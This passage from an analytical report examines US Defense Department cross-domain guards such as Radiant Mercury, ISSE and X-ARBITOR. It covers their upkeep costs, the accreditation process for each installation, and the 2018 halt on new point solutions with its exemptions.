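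The risk also depends on overlap between guards, because a leak like the one in the example requires two that carry the same data to the same recipient. Many Radiant Mercury customers have little in common. The guards for a missile-warning feed and a training range in Nevada can have completely different rules without undermining each other. A leak is more plausible with ship tracks, because several of the Navy customers handle them and share them with the same allies.

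### The case for local rules

Some differences between rule sets are justified. A commander may give a close ally precise positions during a joint operation but give a temporary partner only rough ones. Coordinates that are harmless in an exercise may be sensitive near a real submarine patrol. A single national rule would have to be strict enough for the most sensitive case, so it would block information that could safely be shared in other cases. Users would probably respond by requesting exceptions or going back to carrying disks by hand.

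Installations can even differ in which direction of traffic they restrict. Designers of cross-domain systems usually let everything pass from the low side to the high side and restrict only the return traffic. *Implications of Interoperating with Non-Hierarchical Security Domains* (Valle and Djahandari, 2010) points out that this assumes the high side is entitled to see everything on the low side. Two allies, or two secret aircraft programs, may each have something to hide from the other. Their guard then needs restrictions in both directions, and neither side can write the whole rule set alone.

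Common rules are also risky, because a mistake in one is repeated at every site that uses it. If Command B's rule had been the standard, all twelve guards in the example would have sent exact positions. However, a common rule gets more scrutiny, and one correction can fix every copy.

These arguments justify different rules for different recipients, missions or data, but they are much weaker when two guards send the same report to the same ally. One command may still know something about the ship that the other does not. In that case, the difference should be deliberate and known to both commands, because the stricter rule protects very little while the other guard is still sending the exact position.

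## The Air Force's ISSE guard and the cost of upkeep

While Radiant Mercury was spreading, the Air Force's guard, the Information Support Server Environment (ISSE), was being consolidated onto fewer machines. It reached 160 operational locations at its peak, but an inventory in September 2015 found only 73 systems. They carried 734 channels, about ten each, because several organizations could by then share one machine. A guard needs patches, trained staff and replacement hardware whether it carries one channel or ten, so sharing can save a lot of money.

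### From one link per machine to shared guards

Most of the guard's published history comes from *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016), an article on the website of CSIAC, a Defense Department center for technical information. An Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, released the first version in 1988 as the USAFE Guard, named after the United States Air Forces in Europe. It only distributed messages about new threats. It received accreditation and its present name in 1995. At that time, each installation was a point solution with one transfer method, such as email or a folder for dropping files, so an office that wanted both presumably needed two installations.

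Two later versions made sharing possible. Version 3.4 let several organizations move data between the same two domains, and version 3.6.1 let them move it among more than two. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL Engineers Complete ISSE v3.6 Critical Design Review* (2006) describes version 3.6 as a complete overhaul. Version 3.6 let one controlling domain, such as the Top Secret network JWICS, exchange data in both directions with several others, such as SIPRNet and coalition networks. Under the two-domain design, a headquarters connecting JWICS to three other networks would have needed three guards.

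Sharing a guard also depends on keeping its users' rules separate. Each ISSE channel, or "thread", runs in one direction, so a two-way link needs two. Each channel can have its own security policy, so two organizations can use the same machine without adopting each other's rules, though sharing the machine does not by itself make those rules consistent. But according to CSIAC's article, the unit that hosts the guard sets the filtering criteria, so a tenant that wants to send a new kind of file has to ask the host.

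Gwin and Barrett call version 3.6.1 "enterprise" in today's terms because of what the software can do. But by DoD's definition, an ISSE that a base owns and shares with its neighbors is still a point solution. The drop to 73 systems therefore doesn't show how many point solutions remained.

### Checking the published percentages

Gwin and Barrett summarize the change as "46 percent fewer systems" supporting "298 percent more data". The first figure looks like a slip, because 73 systems is 46 percent of 160, which means the number fell by 54 percent. A 46 percent fall would require a starting point of about 135 systems. That could be the total for a year other than the peak, but the article gives no such number.

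The comparison is also between a number of locations and a number of systems, and one location can have several systems. If the 160 locations had averaged 1.5 systems each, the peak would have been 240 systems and the decline about 70 percent.

The second figure seems to describe channels, since the article gives no measurement of data. If 734 channels is an increase of 298 percent, the earlier number was about 184. If the same slip occurred here, and 734 is really 298 percent *of* the earlier number, that number was about 246. Either is believable for guards that mostly did one thing, because it means between 1.2 and 1.5 channels per location.

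Channels are a poor measure of data volume. One might carry a few lines of text an hour and another a stream of files of up to two gigabytes each. At a NATO exercise in 2014, a single ISSE site in Norway provided 12 channels of video. The amount of data crossing ISSE guards could therefore have grown by much more or much less than 298 percent. The number of channels better indicates the work of writing and maintaining rules, which would have tripled or quadrupled while the number of machines fell by half or more.

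### Eighteen systems become three

The article's best example of consolidation is an unnamed organization that replaced 18 point-to-point systems at seven sites with three enterprise systems at three sites. Gwin and Barrett report savings in engineering support, licenses, power and administration, but they give a figure only for hardware, which fell by 50 percent. The number of systems fell by 83 percent, which exaggerates the saving in equipment because each new system must have used about three times as much hardware as an old one.

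After the change, the organization transferred more than a billion files a year, or about 32 every second, but the article gives no figure for the year before. The organization also upgraded its ISSE software during the migration, and the article attributes the faster transfers to both the upgrade and the consolidation. Upgrading all 18 guards without consolidating them might have achieved much of the same speed. The article calls the migration a "major effort" but doesn't give its cost, so outsiders can't calculate how long the savings took to repay it.

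The main objection to a shared guard is that its failure stops data transfers for everyone who uses it. Gwin and Barrett raise this objection but call it a minor concern. Their article ends with the ISSE office's telephone number, so it may have been written partly to promote the guard.

Suppose, for illustration, that each guard is out of service 1 percent of the time and that users are spread evenly among the guards. The average user then loses about 88 hours a year whether the organization has 18 guards or three. With three guards, failures are rarer, but each one cuts off a third of the users instead of one-eighteenth. These larger outages could matter a great deal for missile warnings but hardly matter for orders of spare parts, which can wait a few hours.

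Shared guards may also fail less often, or recover faster, because the host can charge its tenants fees and employ full-time administrators. The article reports that important data became more available after the migration. The organization could further reduce the risk of outages if its three guards backed each other up. Each would have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity so that, if one failed, the other two could absorb its load. Every tenant's rules would also have to be loaded and approved on a second guard in advance, which would bring back some of the approvals that sharing avoids.

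Planned outages are also harder to schedule on a shared guard. A local administrator can patch a small guard on a quiet evening, but patching a shared guard that has no backup interrupts every tenant. The host has to find a time that suits them all, which may delay urgent patches.

### What a guard needs after installation

The ISSE office surveys a new site, installs the system and trains the administrators. It then runs a 24-hour help desk and charges an annual support fee that covers one visit. The site's administrators do the daily work of installing security patches, keeping the malware scanners current, reading the logs and adjusting filters when a data format changes. ISSE accepts more than 140 file types. It inspects Microsoft Office files with a commercial program, and the ISSE developers write most of the other filters, so updates come from more than one supplier. Files that the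 filters reject go to the inbox of a reviewer, who has to look at them. When a trained administrator takes another post, the site has to train a replacement.

Many organizations did not keep up with this work. In July 2008 Bailey, the director of the cross-domain management office, wrote that operational experience had shown that fielded devices were not being adequately maintained. She attributed this to customers wanting to share information without being responsible for a device. She gave no numbers, and she was arguing for enterprise services, which she said would solve the problem. Her account is still plausible, because users have little reason to complain about an outdated malware scanner, or a rule that releases too much, when their files still arrive.

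She was probably too confident in the remedy. A provider is more likely to keep up with maintenance because that is its main job, but it can still fall behind. An unpatched shared guard then exposes all of its tenants' networks at once.

### Hardware that expires before the software is ready

Gwin and Barrett describe hardware obsolescence as an "unremitting problem" for the ISSE office. A major version takes several years to reach users because engineers have to develop and test it, government testers test it again, and it then has to finish certification. Each version's operating system works only with certain hardware, and by the time a site can install the new version, the manufacturer may be close to ending support for that hardware. Minor versions can be ready in several months if enough people work on them.

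In 2016 ISSE ran on Solaris, an Oracle operating system with a shrinking number of users. An outside study looked at moving the guard to another operating system. The office stayed with Solaris because the move would have taken a lot of money and staff time while other development continued, and because hardware goes out of date under every operating system. The office was also trying to run ISSE as a virtual machine on SecureView, the laboratory's access CDS, which uses ordinary x86 computers. That would make replacement hardware easier to find, but the guard would depend on the upkeep of a second security product.

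ISSE's successor, X-ARBITOR, illustrates the delays. Its developers designed it to meet Raise the Bar, the NSA's stricter requirements for CDSs, and planned for its laboratory security assessment to begin in 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *Peraton and AFRL unveil X-ARBITOR*. Helfrich (2020) reported in September 2020 that it had entered that assessment. In May 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) announced X-ARBITOR's addition to the baseline list.

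Peraton, the contractor, had promised existing customers a "low-cost, low-impact migration path", but the Air Force still had to support both products three years after the listing. A 2024 order, reported in Defense Daily's *Contract Award Analex Corp doing business as Arcfield Chantilly Virginia*, covers life-cycle support for both ISSE and X-ARBITOR until April 2029. A replacement therefore adds to the total upkeep until the last site has moved.

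### What upkeep costs

Contracts give a rough idea of the central cost. Defense Industry Daily's *USAF Awards ITT $49.9M Contract to Upgrade Cyber Security System* describes a $49.9 million contract, with a fiscal 2009 contract number, to develop ISSE, maintain fielded systems and install a new version. ASDNews' *Peraton Awarded $66M USAF Cross Domain Technology Follow-on* (2018) reports a contract worth $66 million over five years, and Defence Industries' *Arcfield awarded $93M follow-on contract to continue development of cross-domain cyber solutions* (2024) reports one worth more than $93 million over five years. The Air Force opened the 2024 work to competition and received one offer.

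Dividing the $66 million by five years and by the 73 systems counted in 2015 gives about $180,000 per system per year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the count was three years old by then and some of the money went into developing X-ARBITOR. It also leaves out much of each site's own spending, such as administrators' wages.

For shared services there are actual prices. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Defense Working Capital Fund (DWCF) Telecommunications Services Billing Prices for FY 2016* (2015) sets these charges for structured file transfers and web services:

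| Charge | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining, once per customer | $146,714 | $149,648 |
| Developing a new filter, once | $27,552 | $28,103 |
| Running a filter, per month | $5,686 | $5,954 |

The agency had introduced the charges a year earlier, in its *Telecommunications Services Billing Prices for FY 2015* (2014). The monthly fee included help with accreditation, configuration management, a help desk and replacement equipment. At 2016 prices, a new customer with one new filter would pay about $535,000 over five years, and each additional filter would add about $385,000. Cross-domain email and file sharing carried no separate charge because the general network subscription covered them, so a command had little financial reason to buy its own guard for those services.

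### Fixed costs, channel costs and the point where sharing pays

The total cost of a group of guards has two main parts:

total cost per year = (installations × fixed cost of each) + (channels × cost of each)

The fixed cost covers the machine, licenses, patches, administrators and accreditation. The channel cost covers writing, testing and updating the rules for one flow. Sharing equipment reduces the fixed cost but leaves most of the channel cost. According to a DISA notice that OrangeSlices AI reproduces, each customer of the agency's own service needs some development work, such as a filter, and its own accreditation, even on shared equipment.

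The following numbers are invented, except for the joining cost, which is close to DISA's. Fixed costs are $300,000 a year for a small guard and $600,000 for a large shared one, which needs more hardware and full-time staff. Each organization that moves to the shared guard pays a one-time joining cost of $150,000, equivalent to $30,000 a year over five years, plus $50,000 a year for network links and coordination with the host. Channel costs are the same either way, so the comparison omits them.

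| Organizations sharing one guard | Separate guards, per year | Shared guard, per year | Joining and coordination, per year | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $160,000 | –$160,000 |
| 3 | $900,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| 6 | $1,800,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 | $720,000 |

A guard shared by two organizations costs more than separate guards, one shared by three costs slightly less, and one shared by six costs far less. The ISSE customer replaced 18 guards with three, or six old guards for each new one. On these assumptions, that saves about $2.2 million a year.

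The calculation is different for a single command because it pays the provider's prices. Suppose its own guard costs $300,000 a year plus $20,000 per channel, and each channel needs a new DISA filter. DISA's service is then cheaper for four channels, at about $338,000 a year against $380,000, but more expensive for five, at $415,000 against $400,000. A command with many unusual data flows may therefore save money by refusing the shared service, even if the military as a whole would spend less by running fewer machines.

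If the same command neglects its guard by skipping patches, leaving its administrator untrained and putting off hardware replacement, it might run the guard for $150,000 a year plus the channel costs. The guard would then look cheaper than paying DISA's fee for three or more channels. But that fee covers work the command is not doing, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of maintaining the guard properly.

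AFRL advises organizations to use an enterprise service if possible, then an existing product without changes, and to modify a product only if neither will do. It also notes that a particular site or mission may need a CDS at the tactical edge. Some sites can't rely on a distant provider. If a ship sends its tracks through a guard ashore, it can't use that guard when it loses its satellite link, whereas a guard on board can keep passing tracks between the ship's own networks.

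## The approval process that each installation had to pass

An office needed permission to connect its own guard before it could run one. The military tests each version of a product such as Radiant Mercury once in a laboratory, but it approves every installation separately and reviews each approval every year. Ten commands that buy the same guard therefore each repeat much of the same work.

### The Secret and Below process of 1997

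The common process for guards on Secret networks dates from March 20, 1997, when Emmett Paige Jr., the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence, signed a memorandum on "Secret and Below Interoperability", or SABI. According to the Department of Defense's *Secret and Below Interoperability (SABI)* (1997), many organizations had connected their Secret systems to unclassified ones because critical missions required it. Secrets could leak out through such a connection, and something harmful could get in. Because Secret systems were interconnected, each connection to an unclassified system affected every organization on the Secret network.

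Under the new rules, an organization had to choose from the NSA's published list of products and configurations, and set up its choice as the list described. It then went through a standard accreditation process, and the authority responsible for the network had to agree to the connection. The NSA and DISA supplied engineers to help with the details of each site. The NSA also had six months to lead work on a common standard of acceptable risk. Organizations with unapproved connections had until the end of fiscal 1998, about eighteen months, to make them comply. The rules did not cover Top Secret networks.

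*SIPRNET Customer Connection Process Guide* (Alvarez, 2002) includes the form that customers filled in to join SIPRNet. They had to give the ticket number of any SABI approval and state whether their network also connected to one at another classification level, even through a guard. If it did, they had to describe the systems, the controls and the information shared. A local official could approve the customer's network for up to three years, but the approval ended early if a change affected the network's security.

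The 1997 rules already had an approved list and a deadline for replacing everything else. Nine years later, officials started work with a list of more than 800 supposed products. That list also covered intelligence networks and manual methods, so it does not directly measure how well the rules worked. The rules probably did little to hold numbers down, because they governed how an organization could join two networks but did not limit how many organizations did so. DoD canceled the memorandum in 2015, when it issued the current instruction, though the Army was still using SABI as a label in 2024.

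### Waits of one to two years

Bailey's July 2008 account describes waits of one to two years that still left needs unmet, but it does not explain how an approved guard could fail its user. One likely reason is that an approval covers only the flows in the original request. A unit that asked in 2006 to send text messages to an ally might have needed to send video by 2008, and changing the guard required another request.

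Her figure also does not separate two kinds of delay. A new product had to wait for laboratory testing, while a guard already on the baseline list needed only site approval, which may have been quicker. Still, separate buying must have lengthened waits, because each program that bought its own guard added a case to the queue.

In the same month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the headquarters of each command, service and agency responsible for endorsing and validating its own organizations' requests. This could eliminate weak requests earlier, but it added another step to the process.

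### One request through the current process

A logistics command might want its own guard to send lists of spare parts from SIPRNet down to NIPRNet, and might pick a product that other commands already run. DoD's 2015 instruction assigns responsibility for the decisions, and DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide (CPG)* (2020) sets out the steps and documents. Four bodies besides the command take part.

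| Body | Official name | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Support office | Cross Domain Support Element of the service or agency | Whether the need is real and the papers are ready for the boards |
| Technical board | Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board | Which product or service to recommend, and whether the risk rating is right |
| Working group | Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group | Whether the command may have a ticket, run a site test and operate the guard |
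| Risk committee | DoD Information Security Risk Management Committee | Cases outside the limits it has set for the working group |

DISA's *DSAWG Overview* describes the working group as the "community jury" for risk to the shared network. The risk committee sits above it and has delegated most routine cases to it. Since April 2018 the working group has been able to decide on guards whose risk falls within an agreed range, and on some just outside that range. New point solutions that need an exemption from the October 2018 halt go to the risk committee.

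Phase 1 determines whether the command needs a CDS. The support office may find another way to meet the need, or an enterprise service that can carry the data. If a separate guard still seems necessary, the office opens a request in a database on SIPRNet. It attaches the first part of the Cross Domain Appendix, which sets out the requirement, and a memorandum validating the need, signed by a colonel or equivalent with authority to release funds. The technical board checks the need and recommends a product. The working group then either approves a ticket or directs the command to an enterprise provider.

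In phase 2 the command designs the installation, completes the second part of the appendix and writes a plan for the site test. Several offices contribute to a risk report. The support office usually rates the sensitivity of the data and most of the risk of attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency rates the partner at the other end, and DISA rates the threat from the networks the guard will connect to. The technical board votes on the combined rating and may recommend extra protections, and the working group decides whether the test can go ahead.

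The command must also have signed authorization from its own official, a valid approval to connect its network, and a current network diagram showing the guard. DISA then issues a temporary letter for the site test, which normally lasts two weeks within a 90-day window.

Phase 3 covers the test and its results, which the support office compares with the plan's predictions. If they differ, the office revises the risk rating and the case goes back to both boards. If they match, the logistics command can usually avoid going back to the boards because its product is already in use elsewhere in the department. In such cases, the working group can approve the test and later operation together, provided the technical board has asked for no extra protections. Even after a favorable vote, the command has to wait for DISA's authorization letter before it can begin operating.

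Phase 4 continues for as long as the guard is in use. The boards can approve operation for up to three years, but DISA reissues the yearly letter only after an annual review. For the review, the command submits a self-assessment, and its authorizing official states in a memorandum that the command still needs the guard, that its configuration has not changed and that staff have tested it. Inspectors visit at least once every three years. The letter is valid only while the surrounding network is approved, so a guard that works properly can still lose its permission to operate if the network's approval expires.

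The boards' calendar adds delays. Both boards meet once a month, and the support office must submit each case 14 days ahead. A command that misses the deadline by a day waits about six weeks for a hearing, unless officials agree to an electronic vote. For an urgent mission, the working group's chair can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours, and the command then goes through the normal process. A wait of many months is therefore not technically necessary, but the fast route means accepting a risk before the full review.

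### Testing the product and approving the site

A certified laboratory examines a new product away from any live network, and the NSA conducts or oversees penetration testing, in which testers try to defeat the product's defenses. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* puts the laboratory assessment at six to nine months. Owl, which sells these devices, says that writing and revising the security design beforehand typically takes even longer. A product that passes can be added to the baseline list, and later buyers do not have to repeat the assessment.

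The site test checks what a laboratory test cannot, such as how local staff have configured the guard and how well the surrounding network protects it. Officials may also send a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to look for unknown weaknesses. Developers must deal with every high-risk finding from the laboratory before the site test begins.

Owl's account of the ratings helps explain why a laboratory pass is not enough. Officials weigh the laboratory's technical rating together with the risks from the data and the partner. The technical rating stays the same wherever the guard is installed, but the other ratings depend on the installation.

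| Work | Who can reuse it |
|---|---|
| Laboratory assessment and penetration test | Every buyer of the same version |
| Installation instructions and test procedures | Other sites, with local changes |
| Ratings of the data and the partner | Sites with the same data and networks, if officials accept earlier ratings |
| Site test results | Identical guards that staff install and test together |
| Authority to operate and annual review | Nobody else, apart from approved sets of identical guards |

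A product must return to the laboratory if it gets new filters or major changes to its security settings, although only the affected parts need testing. A command with an unusual data format may therefore need a laboratory assessment as well as a site test, even if it buys a listed guard.

Adding a channel to a running guard or upgrading its software, which normally requires a new ticket, sends the logistics command back to phase 2. DISA notes that this happens often on enterprise services as they add channels. To avoid a gap in service, the working group sometimes lets a changed guard operate for 30 days immediately after the site test, before the support office has reviewed the results. Minor patches can skip the full procedure if the technical board agrees.

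### One guard, one record in the Army

DoD lets an organization authorize a CDS either as its own system or as a component of a larger one. The Army chief information officer's memorandum *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) requires Army units to authorize guards on Secret and lower networks as separate systems. Each guard needs its own authority to operate, authority to connect and record in eMASS, the database that tracks system approvals.

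Two senior officials must sign for each installation, in addition to the approvals from the working group and the risk committee. One accepts the risk of operating and maintaining the guard, and the other accepts the risk of connecting it to the Army's network. The unit may not buy the equipment until it has department-level approval, which should prevent it from arguing for approval because the money is already spent.

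The memorandum briefly explains its strictness by citing deficiencies in the development, deployment and use of earlier Army CDSs. Separate records also make guards easier to find. An official searching the database may never notice a guard that a unit has authorized as one component among hundreds. However, separate records require a full set of documents for each guard, even when guards differ only in location.

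The Army makes an exception for a CDS built into a type of vehicle, such as the Abrams tank. Under DoD's rule for identical units, known as repeatable accreditation, one record covers the whole type and includes the number in operation, which is 1,480 in the memorandum's sample note.

### Ten guards compared with ten channels

Suppose ten commands at ten locations each need one data flow. Each can install its own guard, or all ten can share a ten-channel guard run by an enterprise provider. Assume that the product is already in use, the provider submits all ten channels together, and nothing changes for three years. The following counts use DISA's rules, run through the renewal on the third anniversary, and exclude any decisions by the risk committee.

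| Step | Ten separate guards | One shared guard |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of the need (phase 1) | 10 | 11 |
| Approvals of the design (phase 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Authorities to operate the guard | 10 | 1 |
| Site tests | 10 | 1 |
| Renewals of the authorization letter | 30 | 3 |
| Annual memorandums from officials | 30 | 33 |
| Annual self-assessments | 30 | 3 |

The first three rows add up to 30 approvals for the separate guards and 13 for the shared one. Sharing a guard also cuts site tests from ten to one and renewals from 30 to three. On the third anniversary, the boards have to consider extensions for all ten separate guards, but only one for the provider's shared guard.

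The shared service has the higher count in two rows of the table. In phase 1, each customer must still get its need approved, and the provider needs an approval for its own system, for a total of 11 approvals. At each annual review, every customer's authorizing official confirms that the need remains, and the provider's official adds a memorandum on the guard's configuration and testing. The customers' memorandums are easier to write than those for a separate guard, however, because their officials do not have to vouch for any equipment.

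These counts overstate the saving in labor because a guard with ten channels takes longer to test than a guard with one. In a hypothetical case, testers need three working days for each machine and its surroundings, plus one day for each channel. Ten separate tests would then take 40 days and the shared test 13, a saving of about two-thirds rather than nine-tenths. The shared test would also overrun the usual two weeks, so the provider would have to ask for more time.

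Assuming that all ten channels arrive together favors the shared guard, because in practice customers join over several years. Under the provider's shortened procedure, the boards do not vote again on the design when a new flow closely matches an existing one. But if every new customer needs a different filter or another pair of networks, the shared guard could need as many design approvals and site tests as ten separate guards, though far fewer renewals. Sharing therefore saves the most approval work when the customers' data is similar, which is also when separate guards are hardest to justify.

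There seems to be no public estimate of what one approval costs. Much of the expense is salaries the military pays anyway, such as those of the engineers who write the test plan and the officials who read it. A program manager comparing the cost of a separate guard with DISA's fees could easily leave those salaries out.

### Why officials review each pair of networks

Much of this repetition is justified because a guard's risk depends on the two networks it joins. For example, two identical guards on SIPRNet might have the same rules, but one connects to a closed test range and the other to NIPRNet, which has gateways to the internet. If a researcher finds a flaw in the guards' filter, an attacker who has broken into NIPRNet may be able to exploit it at once, while an attacker targeting the test range's guard would first have to get into an isolated network. Approving the NIPRNet guard based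 on the test range's paperwork would therefore be a serious mistake.

The boards also consider whether a command can manage and defend the guard. As evidence, DoD has US Strategic Command give them the command's past inspection results and its record of following security orders. A good record at one base is weak evidence about another. A bad connection endangers everyone on the Secret network, so there is a strong case for letting outsiders judge each connection, as Paige argued in 1997.

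The process is also lighter for some low-risk devices. A receiver for time signals or satellite positioning can qualify as having minimal impact if it is isolated from general traffic. Such devices usually skip the risk analysis and can get a letter that lasts three years.

But the need to assess the two networks that a guard joins justifies less repetition than the process requires. If eight of the ten guards in the example join SIPRNet to NIPRNet and carry the same kind of file, the ratings of the networks and the partner should be much the same for all eight. Reviewers would still need to check the local configuration, the staff and any differences in the sensitivity of the data.

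DoD accepts in principle that one organization can rely on another's evidence, which it calls reciprocity. Under its instruction, officials should run only the tests that a new environment makes necessary, without repeating earlier ones. The first organization therefore has to share its security plan, installation steps, test procedures and results. Bailey's office had drafted a single process with similar aims by 2008, when she described the obstacle as more cultural than technical.

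The department already relies heavily on an intelligence agency's own evidence when one of the agency's guards connects to a Defense Department network. The agency registers the guard and submits its authorization and site test results. The working group's chair can then authorize a letter without sending the guard through the four phases. If officials can accept a guard from another part of government on that basis, it is hard to see why two commands within the department should each have to prove the same things.

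One obstacle to reusing test results is that an official who relies on someone else's test shares the blame if it was wrong, while the applicant saves most of the time. The old results may also describe a configuration that the second site has since changed. Requesting a new review is therefore safer for the official, even when it adds little to the network's security.

Reciprocity also leaves much of the work to be done. In the example, the boards might approve one design for the eight similar guards and one for each of the other two, reducing design approvals from ten to three. The ten commands would still need ten site tests and 30 renewals, because somebody has to check that each machine is set up correctly and that its owner still needs it.

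## The 2018 halt on new point solutions and its exemptions

On October 10, 2018, the Pentagon's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment suspended the purchase and installation of new point solutions throughout the Department of Defense. The suspension addressed the total number of guards, whereas the ordinary approval process considered only whether each guard's risk was acceptable. Commands could still request an exemption for a guard of their own, and several kinds of device, including the most numerous, did not have to go through the exemption procedure.

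### Three versions of the same preference

By then the department had preferred shared services for a decade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Defense Information System Network (DISN)* (2008), an instruction that also gave the cross-domain office its role in approvals, required a command to use an enterprise service if one was available. If none was, the command had to use a "centralized" solution, which a single military service or agency owned and ran for several organizations. It could install its own guard from the baseline list only if neither was available.

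Shared services were only starting to appear in 2008, so that test was easy to pass and the ranking probably stopped few purchases.

In 2015 DoD changed its criterion for allowing point solutions from whether a shared service was available to whether one could do the job. Components could consider a point solution "only when an enterprise solution cannot meet" the requirement. DoD also removed the centralized option from its ranking.

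The 2015 instruction also applied to guards already in use. Officials had to consider moving a guard's traffic to an enterprise service at each periodic security review, when the product went onto the sunset list, or when a major upgrade reopened its authorization.

On paper, the department had already ruled out most of what it suspended in 2018. The halt changed the default and raised the amount of proof required. A command now needed a written answer from the providers. If it turned down a provider's offer, it could also need a general's signature and a decision from the department's highest risk committee. Senior officials had to restate the same preference twice in ten years, which suggests that commands had found it easy to argue for exceptions to the earlier versions.

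The suspension took effect at once, but the risk committee did not approve detailed guidance until June 2, 2019, almost eight months later. Until then, a command with an urgent need had only the memorandum's outline of how to get an exemption.

### How a command asks for an exemption

DISA's 2020 connection guide describes the procedure, which is part of the first phase of the ordinary approval process, before the boards consider the request. The logistics command that wants its own guard to send parts lists from SIPRNet to NIPRNet would go through the procedure as follows.

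The command first completes a questionnaire with its service's support office. They use it to compare the proposed guard with two sets of criteria, one for tactical guards and one for point solutions in general. A colonel or civilian equivalent signs the questionnaire for the command, and the support office reviews and signs it too.

If the guard is not tactical, the support office sends the questionnaire to the appropriate enterprise providers. Each provider states in its own part whether it can support the requirement. DISA's summary of the procedure lists no deadline for the answer. If a provider can support the requirement and the command agrees, the exemption procedure ends and the case goes to the boards as a request for the shared service.

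If the command disagrees, or if the providers cannot support the requirement, the support office checks whether the guard meets the criteria for point solutions. If the guard falls short, the command has to write a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing the shortfalls. The command may also have to plan a later move to a provider, or state that it intends to justify not moving to the risk committee.

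The support office sends all this to the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, which decides whether the command needs an exemption memorandum. It can require one if the command is not using a provider, or if the plan to fix the shortfalls is too slow for the Raise the Bar schedule.

The program manager signs the memorandum, and the support office and the national office each add a signed recommendation. The head of the military service or agency then has to sign, at the level of a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive. The case goes to the technical board and the working group only after these signatures. They make recommendations, and the risk committee makes the final decision.

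| Providers' answer | Command's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Can support it | Accepts | Request for the shared service, with no exemption |
| Can support it | Refuses | Exemption memorandum if the national office requires one, and a plan for any shortfalls |
| Cannot support it, and the guard meets the criteria | None to make | Ordinary approval, normally without a memorandum |
| Cannot support it, and the guard falls short | None to make | Plan for the shortfalls, and probably a memorandum |

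A command therefore needs six signatures on two documents to get a full exemption, all before it starts to design the installation. That must be a strong reason for most program managers to accept a provider's offer.

It also gives a command that wants its own guard a reason to want providers to say they cannot meet its requirement. The command describes the requirement, and can make it harder to meet by asking for an unusual format or a very short delay. The support office can challenge an inflated description, but it may know less about the mission than the command does. Even so, program managers now have to describe their data in writing, which Bryant found in 2007 they could not do.

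An exemption is more of a postponement than permanent permission if a provider has said that it can meet the need. The exempted command must then submit a plan at the annual review, with a schedule for moving to another solution or adding other protections.

The procedure also affects guards that were already running in 2018. A command has to supply the questionnaire and, where they apply, the memorandum and plan before DISA issues the new ticket for an added channel or a software upgrade. Minor patches can avoid this requirement. A command with an old guard might put off a larger upgrade so that nobody asks why it has not moved to a provider. If many commands did that, the halt would have left some networks with older and weaker software.

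### Devices that avoid the procedure

Three categories of point solution can skip the search for a provider and the exemption memorandum.

| Category | What qualifies | Why it is treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical guards | Guards in combat vehicles, ships and aircraft, or where land links are impossible, unreliable or unlikely to survive | The unit may be unable to reach a provider |
| Minimal-impact devices | Devices that pose very little risk to the department's shared networks | A full review would take more effort than the risk warrants |
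| User access devices | Workstations from which one person views several networks | No files cross, and each user still needs a device |

Besides the time and positioning receivers that get a lighter approval process, the minimal-impact category covers three other cases. The first is a device between networks that are both completely isolated. The second is a connection between two networks of the same classification under different administrators, if the controls at each boundary satisfy both administrators. The third is a one-way tap that copies network traffic into a closed system for analysts to examine. The technical board decides whether a device qualifies.

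DISA gives no reason for exempting user access devices, so the reasons in the table are inferred. The exemption's limits support that inference, because server-based access systems that host several domains must still go through the procedure. A provider could run those systems from a data center, whereas a workstation has to be where its user is. But access solutions are the most numerous type, so this exemption alone left the largest group of cross-domain devices outside the halt.

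The tactical category is easier to apply broadly. The support office of the applicant's own service decides whether a guard belongs in it. That office must notify the national office two weeks before asking the technical board for a decision, but it does not have to wait for a reply. A guard can qualify without meeting every tactical criterion if it fits the general intent and a responsible manager signs a plan to meet the rest.

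A field headquarters with poor communications is a plausible borderline case. Its staff could say that land links are unreliable, and a support office in the same service might agree. The technical requirements for tactical guards limit this kind of relabeling. According to Adam, these guards need active protection against tampering and shielding to contain revealing electronic emissions. An ordinary office guard has neither by default, and adding them would cost money.

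DISA's guide is inconsistent about how far the tactical exemption goes. Its account of the first phase lists tactical guards among the devices that do not need the risk committee's decision, but its answers to common questions exempt only access and minimal-impact devices. A program manager fielding a new vehicle would want to find out early whether its guard needs the committee's decision.

### Guards in vehicles

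A cross-domain guard in an armored vehicle is the hardest case for any limit on point solutions. It might let the vehicle's unclassified sensors report to a Secret command system on board. DoD counts it as a point solution, but no distant provider can replace it, because the crew needs it most when the radio link has failed. Exempting these guards from the halt is therefore reasonable, but since every vehicle in a fleet needs its own, the exemption covers the installations that can multiply fastest.

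The department controls these guards through repeatable accreditation, in which one authorization covers many copies. The first copy goes through the full process. To add others, the owner has to show that they serve the same specific mission, use the same equipment and settings, pass the same kinds of data through the same filters, connect the same networks and operate in a similar risk environment.

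The owner must prove to the working group that the copies are identical, using evidence such as site tests, master configuration disks and disk cloning. It must also have a plan for controlling their proliferation. The owner records each unit's serial number, location, deployment date and local contact, and reports to its support office every month or whenever something changes.

The risk environment is the most awkward condition to apply to a vehicle because the threat changes with every deployment. A tank near the front may carry the same guard as a tank at a training base, but only the tank near the front is in much danger of capture.

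The working group also caps the number of copies, and an owner who wants more has to return with a justification. The baseline list limited the number of products and the 2018 memorandum limited new requests, but neither capped how many guards a program could have. The cap is probably a weak restraint, because each new tank needs a guard and buying more tanks therefore justifies a higher number. The cap is more useful for preventing a program from installing spare copies elsewhere.

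The Department of the Army's 2024 policy lets one record cover every copy on a platform. It gives 1,480 as a sample count to show how to fill in the record. The number is not a count of the guards in Abrams tanks or any other fleet, and the Army does not explain where it came from.

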